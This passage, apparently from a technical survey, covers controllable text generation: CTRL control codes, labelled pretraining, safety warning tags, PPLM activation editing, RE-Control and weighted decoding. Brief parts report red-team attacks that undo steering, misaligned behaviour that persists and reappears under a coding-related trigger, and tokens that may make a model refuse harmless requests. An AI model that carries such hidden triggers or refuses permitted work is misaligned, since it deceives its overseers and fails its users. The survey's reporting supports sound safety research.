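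The same prompt could produce very different text under different codes. After "A knife", the code Horror produced "handle pulled through the open hole in the front", while Reviews produced "is a tool and this one does the job well". A second code could narrow the domain. For example, Reviews followed by a rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, and Reviews followed by a rating of 1.0 produced complaints about a flimsy case.

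The most flexible codes were web addresses. The training data included a large collection of web pages, each labeled with the code Links and its address, and the model learned how the parts of an address relate to the text. Users could then make up addresses. An invented CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister produced a story about Bush and Blair when it contained the year 2007, about Obama and Cameron when it contained 2014, and about Trump and May when it contained 2018. An address containing "star-spotted" produced an astronomy story with CNN's domain and celebrity gossip with an entertainment site's domain.

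Some codes also worked in combinations that did not appear in the training data. When Keskar and colleagues put the code Diet in front of a translation prompt, CTRL wrote alternating English and German sentences about losing weight. The sentences formed a coherent text, unlike the output of the Translation code, whose training data consisted of shuffled single sentences.

CTRL also introduced a repetition penalty, which is independent of the codes. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the model gave Canberra the highest probability but left some for Sydney and Melbourne, so random sampling would sometimes return a wrong answer. Always taking the most likely token avoids this but tends to repeat the same phrases. Keskar and colleagues therefore chose tokens almost greedily and divided the logit of every token already used by a constant θ, finding that about 1.2 worked well.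 At that value, a used token with a logit of 6 drops to 5, so it goes from 1.65 times as likely as an unused token with a logit of 5.5 to 0.61 times as likely. The formula is flawed because dividing a negative logit by 1.2 raises it, for example from −6 to −5, which makes repetition more likely.

### Asking which code fits a text

A model that can estimate the probability of a text under each code can also run the inference backwards. Bayes' rule gives

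p(c|x) ∝ p(x|c) · p(c),

where p(c) is the prior, the probability of each code before one has seen the text. Keskar and colleagues called this source attribution. The user computes the probability of the same text under every domain code and ranks the codes by the result.

Suppose a sentence about a dispute with a landlord has the probabilities below under three control codes. With equal priors, Legal ranks first. If the priors follow the amount of training text, with 90% for Wikipedia and 5% for each of the others, Wikipedia ranks first even though it gives the sentence the lowest probability.

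| Code | Probability of the sentence, in billionths | Result with equal priors | Result with priors by amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 8 | 67% | 28% |
| Finance | 3 | 25% | 10% |
| Wikipedia | 1 | 8% | 62% |

Keskar and colleagues ran into this problem with the real data and chose equal priors. For "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent.", CTRL then ranked the forums for legal advice, personal finance and frugal living highest. The rankings were fragile. For "Global warming is a lie.", a forum for unpopular opinions ranked first and one for conspiracy theories second. Without the full stop, a forum for simple explanations ranked first and the conspiracy forum dropped out of the top three. The researchers warned that the method measures how well a source predicts a text, not whether the text is true. The method turns a text generator into a classifier, an approach GeDi later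 used with pairs of opposed codes to guide another model.

### What the samples left open

Keskar and colleagues supported their claims about control with printed samples. They did not report how often the output matched the code, ask people to rate it, or train the same network without codes for comparison. The samples show that the codes had large effects, but not how reliable those effects were or whether training with codes reduced the model's general ability. Dathathri and colleagues later supplied some measurements when they used CTRL as a baseline for PPLM.

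Adding a new code also required further training. Users could partly work around this by inventing web addresses, but only for properties that web addresses reveal. Each code also reproduced everything typical of its source. The Horror code produced text resembling posts on r/nosleep, including their first-person narrators and formatting, so a user who wanted a frightening passage in a third-person novel had no code for fear alone. Users also could not tell the model what to avoid. Someone who wanted Reddit text without insults could not request it, and could only choose Wikipedia in the hope of getting fewer insults.

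Choosing a source also meant taking on its biases. For *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) collected 23,679 openings of Wikipedia sentences about people and ideas from 43 groups, such as religions and professions. They had several models complete the sentences and measured properties such as sentiment, toxicity and the balance of male and female words. They tested CTRL with three of its codes: Wikipedia, Thoughts (a forum for passing observations) and Opinion (a forum for debate). CTRL produced text at the extremes of these measures more often under Thoughts and Opinion than under Wikipedia. The difference came from the code, since the weights were identical. The test probably favored the Wikipedia code somewhat, because all the prompts came from Wikipedia.

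### Learning from bad text under its own label

In CTRL, codes recorded where a text came from. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used codes to record whether a text was acceptable. An automatic scorer, such as a classifier for toxic comments, rated how acceptable each sentence in the training data was. Sentences that scored above a threshold received a marker meaning "good", and the rest received one meaning "bad". The model learned from all the sentences, and after training the researchers generated text with only the good marker in front.

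The probability of a sentence in the training data is a mixture of two parts:

p(x) = p(good) · p(x|good) + p(bad) · p(x|bad)

An ordinary language model imitates the whole mixture of text in its training data, so it generates toxic sentences about as often as they appear there. Sampling with the good marker in front draws only from p(x|good). The toxic sentences still help train the weights, which store grammar and facts for both kinds of text. Deleting those sentences from the training data would also remove the toxic part of the mixture, but the model would lose whatever else it could have learned from them.

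Korbak and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. The average toxicity score of 4,096 samples was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training with markers, a reduction of 92%. They ran similar experiments on leaks of personal information and on Python code that broke a style guide. Marking individual sentences or lines worked substantially better than marking whole documents. For toxicity and personal information, they also prevented the model from writing either marker (Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, 2024), so a single good marker at the start had to control the whole sample.

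Deleting low-scoring documents came first or second on the scores for unwanted content in all three tasks, and beat the markers on code style. But for personal information and code, it moved the model's output further from that of GPT-3, which the researchers used as a rough sign of lost ability. The markers gave the best balance overall, and models trained with them roughly matched ordinary ones on language tests, though they did worse on programming problems. In the toxicity task, the same classifier labeled the training sentences and scored the samples, so the model may have learned to avoid what this classifier detects, which is not quite the same as what people find offensive.

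The experiments also compared marking during pretraining with marking only afterwards. On personal information, the score was 0.0013 when the model trained with markers throughout, 0.0018 when only the second half of the data had markers, and 0.0023 when only the last tenth did. A second language model then wrote prompts designed to provoke bad output over ten rounds. The model trained with markers throughout took all ten rounds to reach the score that a fine-tuned model reached after one. It was more resistant to attack but far from immune, since its score was still rising at the end.

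CTRL was already designed to let a model learn from one kind of text while writing another. Its training data included one-star reviews and a conspiracy forum, and a user could sample under Wikipedia instead. Ficler and Goldberg had already labeled sentences automatically. The new step was to judge the quality of every sentence, whatever its source, and to include one label only so that the model could avoid it. The comparisons with deletion and fine-tuning were also new, and they turned a convenient way of choosing a style into an argument about when safety training should begin. Korbak and colleagues mention that the developers of Google's PaLM 2 had since obtained good results on toxicity by marking only a fraction of the pretraining data.

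The method's obvious weakness is that the model can still produce the bad text. Anyone who can put the bad marker into the model's input can ask for it, and ordinary text that resembles what usually followed the marker might also prompt it. Work on a different kind of training suggests that this concern is realistic. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models were trained to write insecure code and then trained on examples of helpful, harmless behavior. Their misaligned answers became rarer on standard tests as the second stage grew longer, but persisted even after the longest run when a coding-related instruction came before the question.

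### Web addresses as labels, revisited

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) proposed MeCo, a method that, like CTRL, put web addresses in front of the training text. Its main purpose was to save training data. For the first 90% of training, each document began with the domain name of its website. For the last 10%, the model saw plain documents, so that it would also work well without domain names. A model trained with domain names throughout averaged only 50.3% on ten standard tests when tested without them, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training and 56.7% for MeCo.

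A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the expense, but they found gains at four model sizes and on three collections of web text. Replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well, so the benefit seems to come from marking which documents belong together rather than from what the names mean.

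To steer a model with a name, though, the person choosing the name has to know what it means. Gao and colleagues measured 54.7% accuracy on common-sense questions with no name in front. Adding the name of a trivia site raised accuracy to 60.9%, while adding the name of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. Invented names that suited each test raised MeCo's average by half a point and had almost no effect on a model trained without domain names. Wikipedia's domain name made both models' output less toxic, with a larger effect on MeCo.

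CTRL already put web addresses in front of documents and let users invent new ones. Gao and colleagues added a final training stage without labels, evidence that labels make training more efficient, and measurements of the steering that Keskar and colleagues had only illustrated. They did not examine whether the effect survives the instruction and preference training that present-day chatbots receive. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments on artificial languages, models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden properties of a text from a short prompt, because the labels had usually supplied the answer and left them less practice at inferring it. They caught up only when the prompt was long.

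### Warning tags inside harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted warning tokens only in harmful text, at random positions rather than at the front, up to 5% of each passage's length. The model therefore learned to predict the warning token. The token's probability rises as a passage becomes more harmful, and software can read that probability while the model writes.

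Safe Beam Search keeps several partial texts and extends each with likely next tokens. It then checks the probability that the warning token would come next in each extended version and discards the half with the highest values. It keeps the most likely of the remaining texts and repeats the process. If four candidates have warning probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01, it discards the first two, however fluent they are. Because the rule is relative, it always keeps half the candidates and discards the rest, even when all are harmless or all are harmful.

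For their 1.7-billion-parameter models, Maini and colleagues combined the tags with rewritten versions of harmful web pages, dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and educational texts about ethics. They measured the share of harmful requests that succeeded after further training on school mathematics, which can weaken safety training even though the material is harmless.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
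|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |

The complete package, with tags, lowered the figure to 8.4%. The other data had already produced more than half of the drop from 38.8%, so the tags can't be credited with all of it. Maini and colleagues also report about 8% for a model trained on tags during pretraining and about 30% for one trained on them only during fine-tuning. They say the second model had standard pretraining, so it probably lacked the other safety data too, and the gap can't be attributed to the timing of the tags alone.

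In the second row of the table, a model trained only on the safest pages was easier to misuse, which supports Korbak and colleagues' case for keeping bad text in the training data. This result is consistent with their finding that deleting bad text works well, because they measured what a model writes spontaneously, while Maini and colleagues measured how it responds to harmful requests.

CTRL generates text from a label the user supplies, but with these tags the model predicts the label from the text it has written, and the prediction serves as a warning. CTRL's source attribution also predicted the label from the text, but it required running the model once for every code. Maini and colleagues get a comparable estimate from one extra token of lookahead and use it to choose between continuations during generation. In terms of Bayes' rule, the language model also serves as the attribute model.

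Whether safety learned in pretraining lasts depends on later training. Training on mathematics is a mild test, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a harsher one, in which models were trained further on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. Models whose pretraining had included extra material about well-behaved AI were less misaligned before this training, but about as misaligned as the others after it. These models were pretrained without tags, so tagged pretraining might do better, but the result gives reason to doubt that early training protects a model against every later change.

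### Hundreds of labels in a separate channel

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a successor to CTRL that addresses several of its limits. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with 844 labels, each of which can mark a property as present or absent in the text that follows. They found the labels with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another model's activations into thousands of features, many of them with a recognizable meaning. From 65,536 features, they removed those that were unclear, very rare or very common, and grouped similar ones. They therefore did not have to choose a few properties in advance, and users can ask for less of a property as directly as for more.

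Labels changed every 128 tokens within a document, so the model saw many examples of text changing course. The labels also traveled separately. In CTRL, the code and the text share one input, and later text can drown out the code. Castillo and colleagues describe the problem with a formula. If f is a feature of the text, a standard model predicts the next token by averaging over what f might be:

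p(next token|context) = Σ p(next token|context, f) · p(f|context)

A model that isn't given a text's label f, such as its style, has to infer it from the context. Whoever writes the context therefore controls p(f|context), and a few sentences in the style of Reddit can make the model write like Reddit. A model that receives f as an input does not need to infer it. Castillo and colleagues gave the labels a separate encoder, which the text-generating network can read from but not alter. They also spliced documents together so that the earlier text would predict the later text poorly and the model would have to rely on the labels.

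To test this, the researchers steered models toward concepts from a general benchmark and let an attacker add text to the prompt to undo the steering. After the first attack, their model kept 92% of its original score for expressing the concept. Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary open model steered by a written instruction, kept 26%. Pythia, an older model that the researchers had trained to follow steering instructions, kept 85%. The gap between their model and Pythia was wider against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which undid the steering for 2 of 37 concepts in their model and 21 of 47 in Pythia.

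These tests measure whether a chosen concept stays in the text. They do not directly show that a model would keep refusing dangerous requests. The protection covers only the text input, and attackers who could write vectors into the model's internal layers removed most of the steering. The model had far less training than Qwen and was much weaker on standard tests, scoring 35% against Qwen's 57% on a broad test of knowledge. Labeling took 5% to 10% of the computing budget because the researchers reused the same text about ten times. They estimate that with fresh text throughout, labeling would take about half as much computing as pretraining.

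*MOSAIC* (2026) describes a way to add codes with less training by keeping the language model frozen. Each safety category gets fewer than ten new tokens, and training adjusts only the vectors that represent them. Users can then switch a restriction on or off by adding or removing its tokens. The codes no longer have to be chosen before pretraining, but tokens for different categories can interfere with one another, the number of combinations grows exponentially, and the model may start to refuse harmless requests.

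## PPLM and gradient updates to a model's activations

PPLM leaves the language model frozen and steers it with a separate, much smaller attribute model, whereas control codes put the attribute into the training text. Before each new token, PPLM changes the language model's activations slightly in the direction that raises the attribute model's score. Both the idea and the phrase "plug and play" came from image generation.

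### The image generator behind PPLM

*Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) combined a generator, which turns a compressed code into a picture, with an image classifier, which estimates the probability that the picture shows, for example, a piano. The system changes the picture in small steps until that probability is high. Because the two networks are separate, a user can swap the classifier without retraining the generator. In an earlier version, a generator trained on one collection of photographs produced pictures of ballrooms and jail cells once the researchers attached a classifier for types of place.

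Each step follows the formula

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∇log p(xₜ) + ε₂ ∇log p(y|xₜ) + noise,

where x is the picture and y is the wanted category. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to x raises a quantity fastest. There are two gradients because the system aims at the product p(x) · p(y|x) from Bayes' rule, and taking the logarithm turns a product into a sum. The first makes the picture look more like a typical picture of anything, the second makes it look more like a piano, and the noise gives a different result each time. With ε₁ = 0, only the classifier's opinion counts, and the steps can lead to images that it scores highly but that people can't recognize. Nguyen and colleagues had poor results when they changed the pixels directly and much better ones when they changed the generator's compressed code.

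Gradient steps can't be applied directly to text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount such as 0.01. But a language model's activations are continuous numbers, so Dathathri and colleagues applied the steps to the keys and values that a transformer stores for earlier tokens. They took only a few steps before each token instead of repeatedly revising a whole text. Randomly sampling each token provides the variety that the noise term provided for pictures.

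### One token, step by step

To write one token, PPLM goes through the following steps:

1. The language model processes the text so far, stores its keys and values, H, and computes probabilities for the next token. This is the forward pass.
2. The attribute model computes log p(a|x), a score for how well the text fits the attribute.
3. A backward pass works back through the network from that score and finds how a small change to each stored number would affect it. The result is the gradient.
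4. PPLM scales the gradient and adds it to an edit, ΔH, which starts at zero for each token.
5. It repeats the first four steps with the edited store, H + ΔH, for 3 to 10 updates in total.
6. A final forward pass with the edited store gives new probabilities. PPLM mixes them with the original ones and draws the next token from the ten most likely candidates.

If g is the gradient of log p(a|H + ΔH) with respect to ΔH, the update in the fourth step is

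ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ.

The step size α is the control strength, and ‖g‖ is the gradient's length, which PPLM computes separately for each layer. If a layer's gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5. With α = 0.03 and γ = 1, the settings for sentiment, the update is (0.018, 0.024), which has length 0.03. A gradient of (30, 40) would give the same update. Dividing by the length keeps a layer with very large gradients from overwhelming the others.

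For topics, Dathathri and colleagues set γ to 1.5 and used the largest gradient length seen so far in place of the current one. This weakens the update where a topic word is unlikely to fit, which suits topic control because a text about science needs scientific words only now and then. They also edited only the entries for the five most recent tokens, which gave more fluent passages. For sentiment, they edited the entire stored past.

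The edits carry forward from one token to the next. With a window of five tokens, PPLM can edit each stored entry before generating each of up to five successive tokens, so the text shifts gradually toward the attribute.

### What keeps the text fluent

The attribute score doesn't measure fluency. With a list of science words, the score is highest when every word generated is certain to be on the list, so following the gradient of that score alone leads towards a string of science words. A sentiment classifier has a less obvious version of the same problem because it can give high scores to unnatural text.

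PPLM has two safeguards against this, which together do the work of the ε₁ term in the image generator. The first is the KL penalty on changes to the next-token probabilities. PPLM adds it to the attribute objective with a weight of 0.01 before computing the gradient, so it influences the edits themselves. The second safeguard leaves the edits alone and acts on their result. If p is the original probability of a token and p̃ is its probability after editing, PPLM draws from

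p̃^w · p^(1−w), rescaled to add up to 1.

This is a weighted geometric mean. At w = 1 it equals the edited distribution, and at w = 0 the original one. Dathathri and colleagues found that values of w between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. The original model still has considerable influence at these values, because a geometric mean is very sensitive to small probabilities. Suppose there are only two candidate words, and the edits raise the probability of "experiment" from 0.1% to 50%. After mixing, its probability is 33% at w = 0.9 and 20% at w = 0.8. A word with a very low original probability therefore needs a very large increase from the edits to become likely.

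The safeguards failed when the step size was too large. Dathathri and colleagues had PPLM continue "The potato" on the topic of science with increasing step sizes. At 0.01, the usual value, the text was about research into the health effects of potatoes. At 0.04 it contained confused claims about electrons and chemical bonds, and at 0.05 it broke down into repeating the word "experiment". Stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens greatly reduced the repetition, since the text was on topic by then and GPT-2 could continue it unaided. The researchers also discarded samples with too few distinct n-grams.

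Because of these adjustments, PPLM only approximates Bayes' rule. No setting of the step size, number of updates and mixing weight is known to produce exact samples from p(x|a).

### Word lists and one-layer classifiers

The simpler attribute model is a list of words. Its score is the logarithm of the total probability that the language model gives to the listed words as the next token:

log p(a|x) = log(p(w₁) + p(w₂) + … + p(wₖ))

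The list for science had 48 words, from "astronomy" to "weigh", and required no training. It also affected words outside the list. In one sample about science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws", probably because the gradient changes the model's internal representation of the subject, which many related words depend on. The method could also be crude. Given the prompt "The pizza" and the topic of space, PPLM generated text about a restaurant with "seating space" and "outdoor space".

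Sentiment is harder to capture with a list of words, so Dathathri and colleagues trained a classifier. It averages the language model's final representations over all the tokens in a text and applies a single layer of weights to the average. They trained it on film reviews, but it also worked on other subjects. When steered toward positive sentiment, the model continued "The chicken" with a description of a delicious meal, and when steered toward negative sentiment, it wrote "The chickenpox epidemic".

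The classifier needs a next token to score, but that token doesn't exist yet. PPLM instead uses a blend of all the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities, much as Hu and colleagues did when training their generator. The language model processes the blend as if it were a token, and the classifier scores the result. Because the blend changes smoothly with edits to the stored keys and values, the backward pass can compute the score's gradient with respect to them.

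To combine attributes, PPLM adds their scores, each weighted by its own strength. Dathathri and colleagues used the word lists for politics and space together to generate a story in which a poor man who "wasn't allowed on his own land" leaves for the stars. They also combined word lists with the sentiment classifier. Because the scores are log probabilities, adding them multiplies the probabilities, which is exact only if the attributes are independent given the text.

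Madaan, Bedathur and Saha (2022), in *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness*, point out that multiplying by 1 − p(a|x) specifies the absence of an attribute, which CTRL's codes could not do. To create test cases for other language software, they applied the same kind of edit to BART, a network that reproduces its input, and used about 100 gradient steps to alter an existing sentence. For example, the method could add a place name to a sentence about watching films with friends.

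### How much the updates contributed

Choosing the best of several samples is a simpler way to use an attribute model, so Dathathri and colleagues tested this reranking and gradient updates separately and together. For reranking, they drew samples in batches of ten and kept those with the highest attribute scores. They generated 420 texts per method for seven topics and 90 per method for sentiment. Three annotators judged each pair of texts without knowing which method had produced them, and rated fluency from 1 to 5.

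| Method | Topic relevance | Fluency (topic) | Sentiment accuracy | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Activation updates only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

PPLM's gradient updates produced nearly all of the improvement in topic control. For sentiment, updates alone worked no better than reranking alone and made the text considerably less fluent.

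The sentiment average combines two different results. GPT-2 alone wrote positive text only 3.7% of the time, and the updates raised this to 41.5%. It already wrote negative text 34.8% of the time, and the updates added just three percentage points. Dathathri and colleagues also trained a classifier for clickbait. Annotators judged 36.3% of GPT-2's texts to be in that style, compared with 33.3% after updates. On these figures, updates alone were most useful for attributes that GPT-2 rarely produced without them.

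Yet adding updates to reranking helped in all of these cases. It raised negative sentiment from 54.8% to 72.6% and clickbait from 48.9% to 60.7%. A plausible explanation is that the updates produced both strong examples of the attribute and damaged text, and reranking removed much of the damaged text. Adding reranking to the updates raised fluency from 2.79 to 3.29, which fits this explanation. Even with both techniques, success varied by topic, from 27.2% for military to 69.4% for politics.

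### Comparison with CTRL, weighted decoding and preference training

Annotators compared each rival method with the full version of PPLM by reading the two texts side by side, which probably explains why PPLM's score differs from one comparison to the next.

| Rival method | Attribute | Rival | PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | Topic | 50.0% | 56.0% |
| Weighted decoding | Topic | 35.7% | 47.8% |
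| CTRL | Sentiment | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| Weighted decoding | Sentiment | 18.9% | 61.1% |
| Preference-trained GPT-2 | Positive sentiment | 13.3% | 84.4% |

PPLM roughly matched CTRL, a model more than four times as large that had learned its codes in training. CTRL was tested on only 20 samples per topic, and its results ranged from 100% for religion to 25% for legal text. It had no suitable code for two of the seven topics, military and space, so the researchers left those out. A PPLM user could write a new word list in a few minutes.

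The PPLM paper's result for the preference-trained GPT-2 of Ziegler and colleagues is hard to interpret and is weak evidence about preference training in general. An external classifier found the intended sentiment in 77.8% of that model's texts, but annotators found it in 13.3%, or 26.7% according to the paper's appendix. The model had been trained to continue passages from novels, so short openings such as "The potato" may have suited it badly.

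For topics, the deliberately simple weighted-decoding baseline multiplied the probability of every listed word by eleven and left the model's activations unchanged. It could not make related words outside the list more likely, and Dathathri and colleagues concluded that changing activations was more effective than reweighting the output. Yang and Klein soon found the opposite with FUDGE, which reweights the output using a better predictor. Their human judges rated 74% of FUDGE's texts as on topic, against 45% of PPLM's, with both methods run without reranking.

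### Running time and failed couplets

PPLM was very slow. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) timed it in *GeDi* on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. With ten updates per token, PPLM took 3.116 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the unmodified model. At that rate, a 256-token text takes more than 13 minutes instead of about 15 seconds. Each update needs a forward and a backward pass, and PPLM has to repeat the updates for every token because each edit depends on the text so far. Training the attribute model takes little compute, but generating each text requires all of these updates again.

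PPLM also needs access to the model's internals. Yang and Klein noted in 2021 that GPT-3's public interface did not provide gradients, so PPLM could not control GPT-3.

A third weakness is that PPLM looks only one token ahead. A word list raises the chance of a topic word in the next position, and the classifier scores the text as it would stand one token later. Neither estimates how the text will continue. If the goal is negative text, an opening that praises something scores poorly, even if the sentence would end with a complaint and be suitably negative as a whole.

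Yang and Klein also tested PPLM on their Shakespeare couplets. It succeeded on none of the 154, the same as GPT-2 without control. A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task succeeded on 21%, and FUDGE on 44%. Yang and Klein found that PPLM's predictors for meter and rhyme were very poor. They hypothesize that GPT-2's last hidden layer doesn't hold this information in a form that a small classifier can easily extract. FUDGE's predictors take the text itself as input. A lack of planning seems a less likely cause of PPLM's failure, because the researchers had given its predictors for rhyme and sentence endings the number of syllables left in the line.

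This failure shows that PPLM's tiny classifiers depended on how well the language model already represented an attribute. A single layer of weights can detect sentiment because GPT-2's activations already represent it. If the model represents an attribute poorly, or in a complicated form, the small classifier has little to detect and its gradient is not useful for steering. The classifier is also tied to the model whose representations it uses. When Yang and Klein wanted to make Spanish-to-English translations more formal, a PPLM classifier would have needed Spanish sentences paired with both formal and informal English, while FUDGE needed only English sentences with formality labels.

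### From attributes to rewards

The PPLM paper had already tried a toxicity classifier as the attribute model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended gradient editing to the broader goal of making a chatbot's answers helpful and harmless. It credits plug-and-play text generation as the origin of activation editing and cites PPLM. Its method, RE-Control, keeps PPLM's basic arrangement of a frozen language model, a small separate network that scores the model's activations, and several gradient steps before each token.

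The main change is in what the score predicts. RE-Control starts from a reward model, as preference training does. The reward only becomes available at the end of a response, so Kong and colleagues trained a value function, V, to predict it earlier. If s is the model's state after some token, the value function should satisfy

V(sₜ) = the expected value of V(sₜ₊₁), or the reward itself if the response has ended.

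If three quarters of the model's possible continuations from some point lead to responses with a reward of 6 and the rest lead to responses with a reward of 2, the value at that point, or expected reward, is 5. An edit that makes the better continuations more likely raises this value, even if the better and worse continuations begin with the same word. This addresses PPLM's short lookahead, at least in principle.

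To train the value function, the researchers sampled responses from the unmodified language model, scored them with the reward model and recorded the activations. The value function predicts how well a response will turn out if no further edits follow. In use, however, edits continue until the response ends, so the prediction becomes less reliable as the edits grow. The researchers did only one round of training and kept the edits small, so that the model would stay close to its original state.

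The edit, u, starts at zero before each token, and the update is simpler than PPLM's:

u ← u + α ∇V(s + u)

RE-Control has no KL penalty and doesn't mix in the original probabilities, so it relies on a small step size and a limited number of steps to stay close to the original model. When Kong and colleagues made the updates stronger, the reward rose and then fell, and coherence and diversity scores dropped almost to zero. This resembles PPLM's collapse into "experiment", except that RE-Control uses a reward model instead of a word list.

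The experiments used Vicuna-7B, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, and conversations from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. The win rate is the share of 300 responses that GPT-4 rated above the response people had preferred.

| Method | Win rate | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B alone | 57.6% | 0.60 hours |
| One fixed vector added throughout | 64.3% | 0.65 hours |
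| Written instruction to be helpful and harmless | 66.0% | 0.69 hours |
| Controlled decoding, which reweights tokens by predicted reward | 74.6% | 32.13 hours |
| RE-Control | 75.6% | 0.85 hours |
| RE-Control and written instruction | 80.3% | 0.93 hours |

The one-point lead over controlled decoding amounts to three responses and is probably noise, but the difference in running time is large. On Falcon-7B, a weaker model, RE-Control raised the win rate from 42.3% to 58.0% and roughly tripled the running time, far less than PPLM's fiftyfold slowdown.

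RE-Control is fast because its authors edited only the last vector before the logits. The gradient then has to pass through the value function, a network of two or three layers, and not through the whole language model. But this choice also removed something that had distinguished PPLM. If o is the last vector and W is the matrix that converts it into logits, the edited logits are

W(o + u) = Wo + Wu.

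The edit adds Wu to the original logits and leaves the stored keys and values untouched. Kong and colleagues suggest that RE-Control may do well because editing activations is more flexible than changing the final token probabilities. In the version they tested, though, the edit only changes those probabilities, so it can influence later text only through the token the model draws. Their theory also covers edits to the keys and values, but they left those edits for future work.

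### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Training the value function takes substantial work. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) criticizes Kong and colleagues' method for needing 349,000 prompts from SHP, a dataset of preferences between Reddit comments, and for having to store the resulting activations. It instead proposes drawing random candidates in the space of the same last vector and weighting them by how good they are, a technique called importance sampling.

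*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) also uses no value function, and it edits the whole response at once instead of token by token. It treats the ideal target of preference training, p(x) · exp(r(x)/β), as an energy function over continuous representations of a response. It then searches for good responses by Langevin sampling, in which each step follows a gradient and adds random noise. The image generator used an approximate form of the same procedure. The reward model can score a complete response at every step, so the method does not need to predict future reward. The paper describes PPLM as a method for particular attributes such as topic and sentiment, and its own goal as general alignment. The two methods differ more in the scoring model than in the mechanics, since PPLM accepts any attribute model that can supply gradients.

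*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* criticizes existing methods for ignoring how an edit in one layer changes as it passes through later layers. It found experimentally that, for small changes, a transformer's layers behave almost like linear functions, in models of several sizes and designs. If so, multiplying by one matrix per layer is enough to predict an edit's effect on later layers, and control theory's established methods for linear systems can be used to calculate suitable corrections. PPLM obtained similar information from its backward passes, but with much more computation.

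The most direct successor to RE-Control changes only how the value function learns. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, observe that the usual datasets contain pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, but that RE-Control trains on individual reward scores. They added a margin loss,

−log σ(V(preferred) − V(rejected)),

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred response has a value of 5 and the rejected one a value of 3, the loss is 0.13. If the values are the other way round, it is 2.13. A second new term keeps the value of the model's own response close to that of the preferred one.

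The second term was necessary. With the margin loss alone, one win rate for Vicuna-7B fell from 85.4% to 82.5%, probably because the edits exploited errors in a value function that now exaggerated differences. With both terms, it was 85.6%. Pref-CTRL takes 100 gradient steps per token, ten times PPLM's maximum. This is practical because the gradients again pass only through a small network.

Three language models judged the responses to 1,000 prompts from each dataset. The table gives the win rates as judged by GPT-5.1. For comparison, it includes DPO, which fine-tunes the language model itself on preference pairs.

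| Dataset and model | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | 53.5% | 53.7% | 56.3% |
| SHP, Hermes-3 8B | 60.9% | 61.4% | 65.8% |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | 73.3% | 74.6% | 81.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes-3 8B | 73.1% | 73.6% | 75.8% |

Pref-CTRL improved slightly on RE-Control in every row, but the gain depended on the judge. For Vicuna-7B on SHP, it rose from 0.2 points to 6.7 with a Llama-based judge. On two datasets not used in training, the gains were about two points. Fine-tuning scored higher in all four rows, so the reason to edit activations here is to avoid changing the model's weights, not to get better responses.

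Ashrafi and colleagues also compared their method with reranking, which draws several responses and keeps the best. For Hermes-3 on HH-RLHF, reranking had win rates of 85.3%, 78.9% and 72.1% from the three judges, while Pref-CTRL had 85.7%, 84.3% and 73.6%. Two of the three margins are small, whereas PPLM's updates had more than quadrupled topic relevance when reranking barely changed it. Reranking may have come closer here partly because these chatbots already gave acceptable answers to most prompts, so a few extra draws usually found a good one. The tests covered only single questions, and Ashrafi and colleagues warn that long conversations may need further changes to the method and that the step size may need retuning for each new domain.

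## Weighted decoding and FUDGE, which score each candidate token

PPLM edits a model's activations to change the probability of the next token. Weighted decoding instead changes the probabilities directly, by adding an outside score to each candidate token's logit. It needs no gradients, so it works with any model whose output probabilities are available. However, it is hard to find a score for a single token that reflects how the whole text will turn out.

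### Points for individual words

Early versions mostly scored words one at a time. Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, built an interactive poetry generator in which a recurrent network supplied the word probabilities and a separate component allowed only words that fit the meter and rhyme. The program ranked the allowed words by

log p(w) + λ₁f₁(w) + λ₂f₂(w) + …

where each f is a feature of the word and each λ is its weight. The eight features included topic words, positive sentiment, alliteration, repetition and membership of a list of curse words. A word the user had banned got a weight of −5, which is equivalent to making it about 148 times less likely. Users set most of the other weights with sliders, and in 71% of 62 sessions they rated at least one adjusted poem above the default one.

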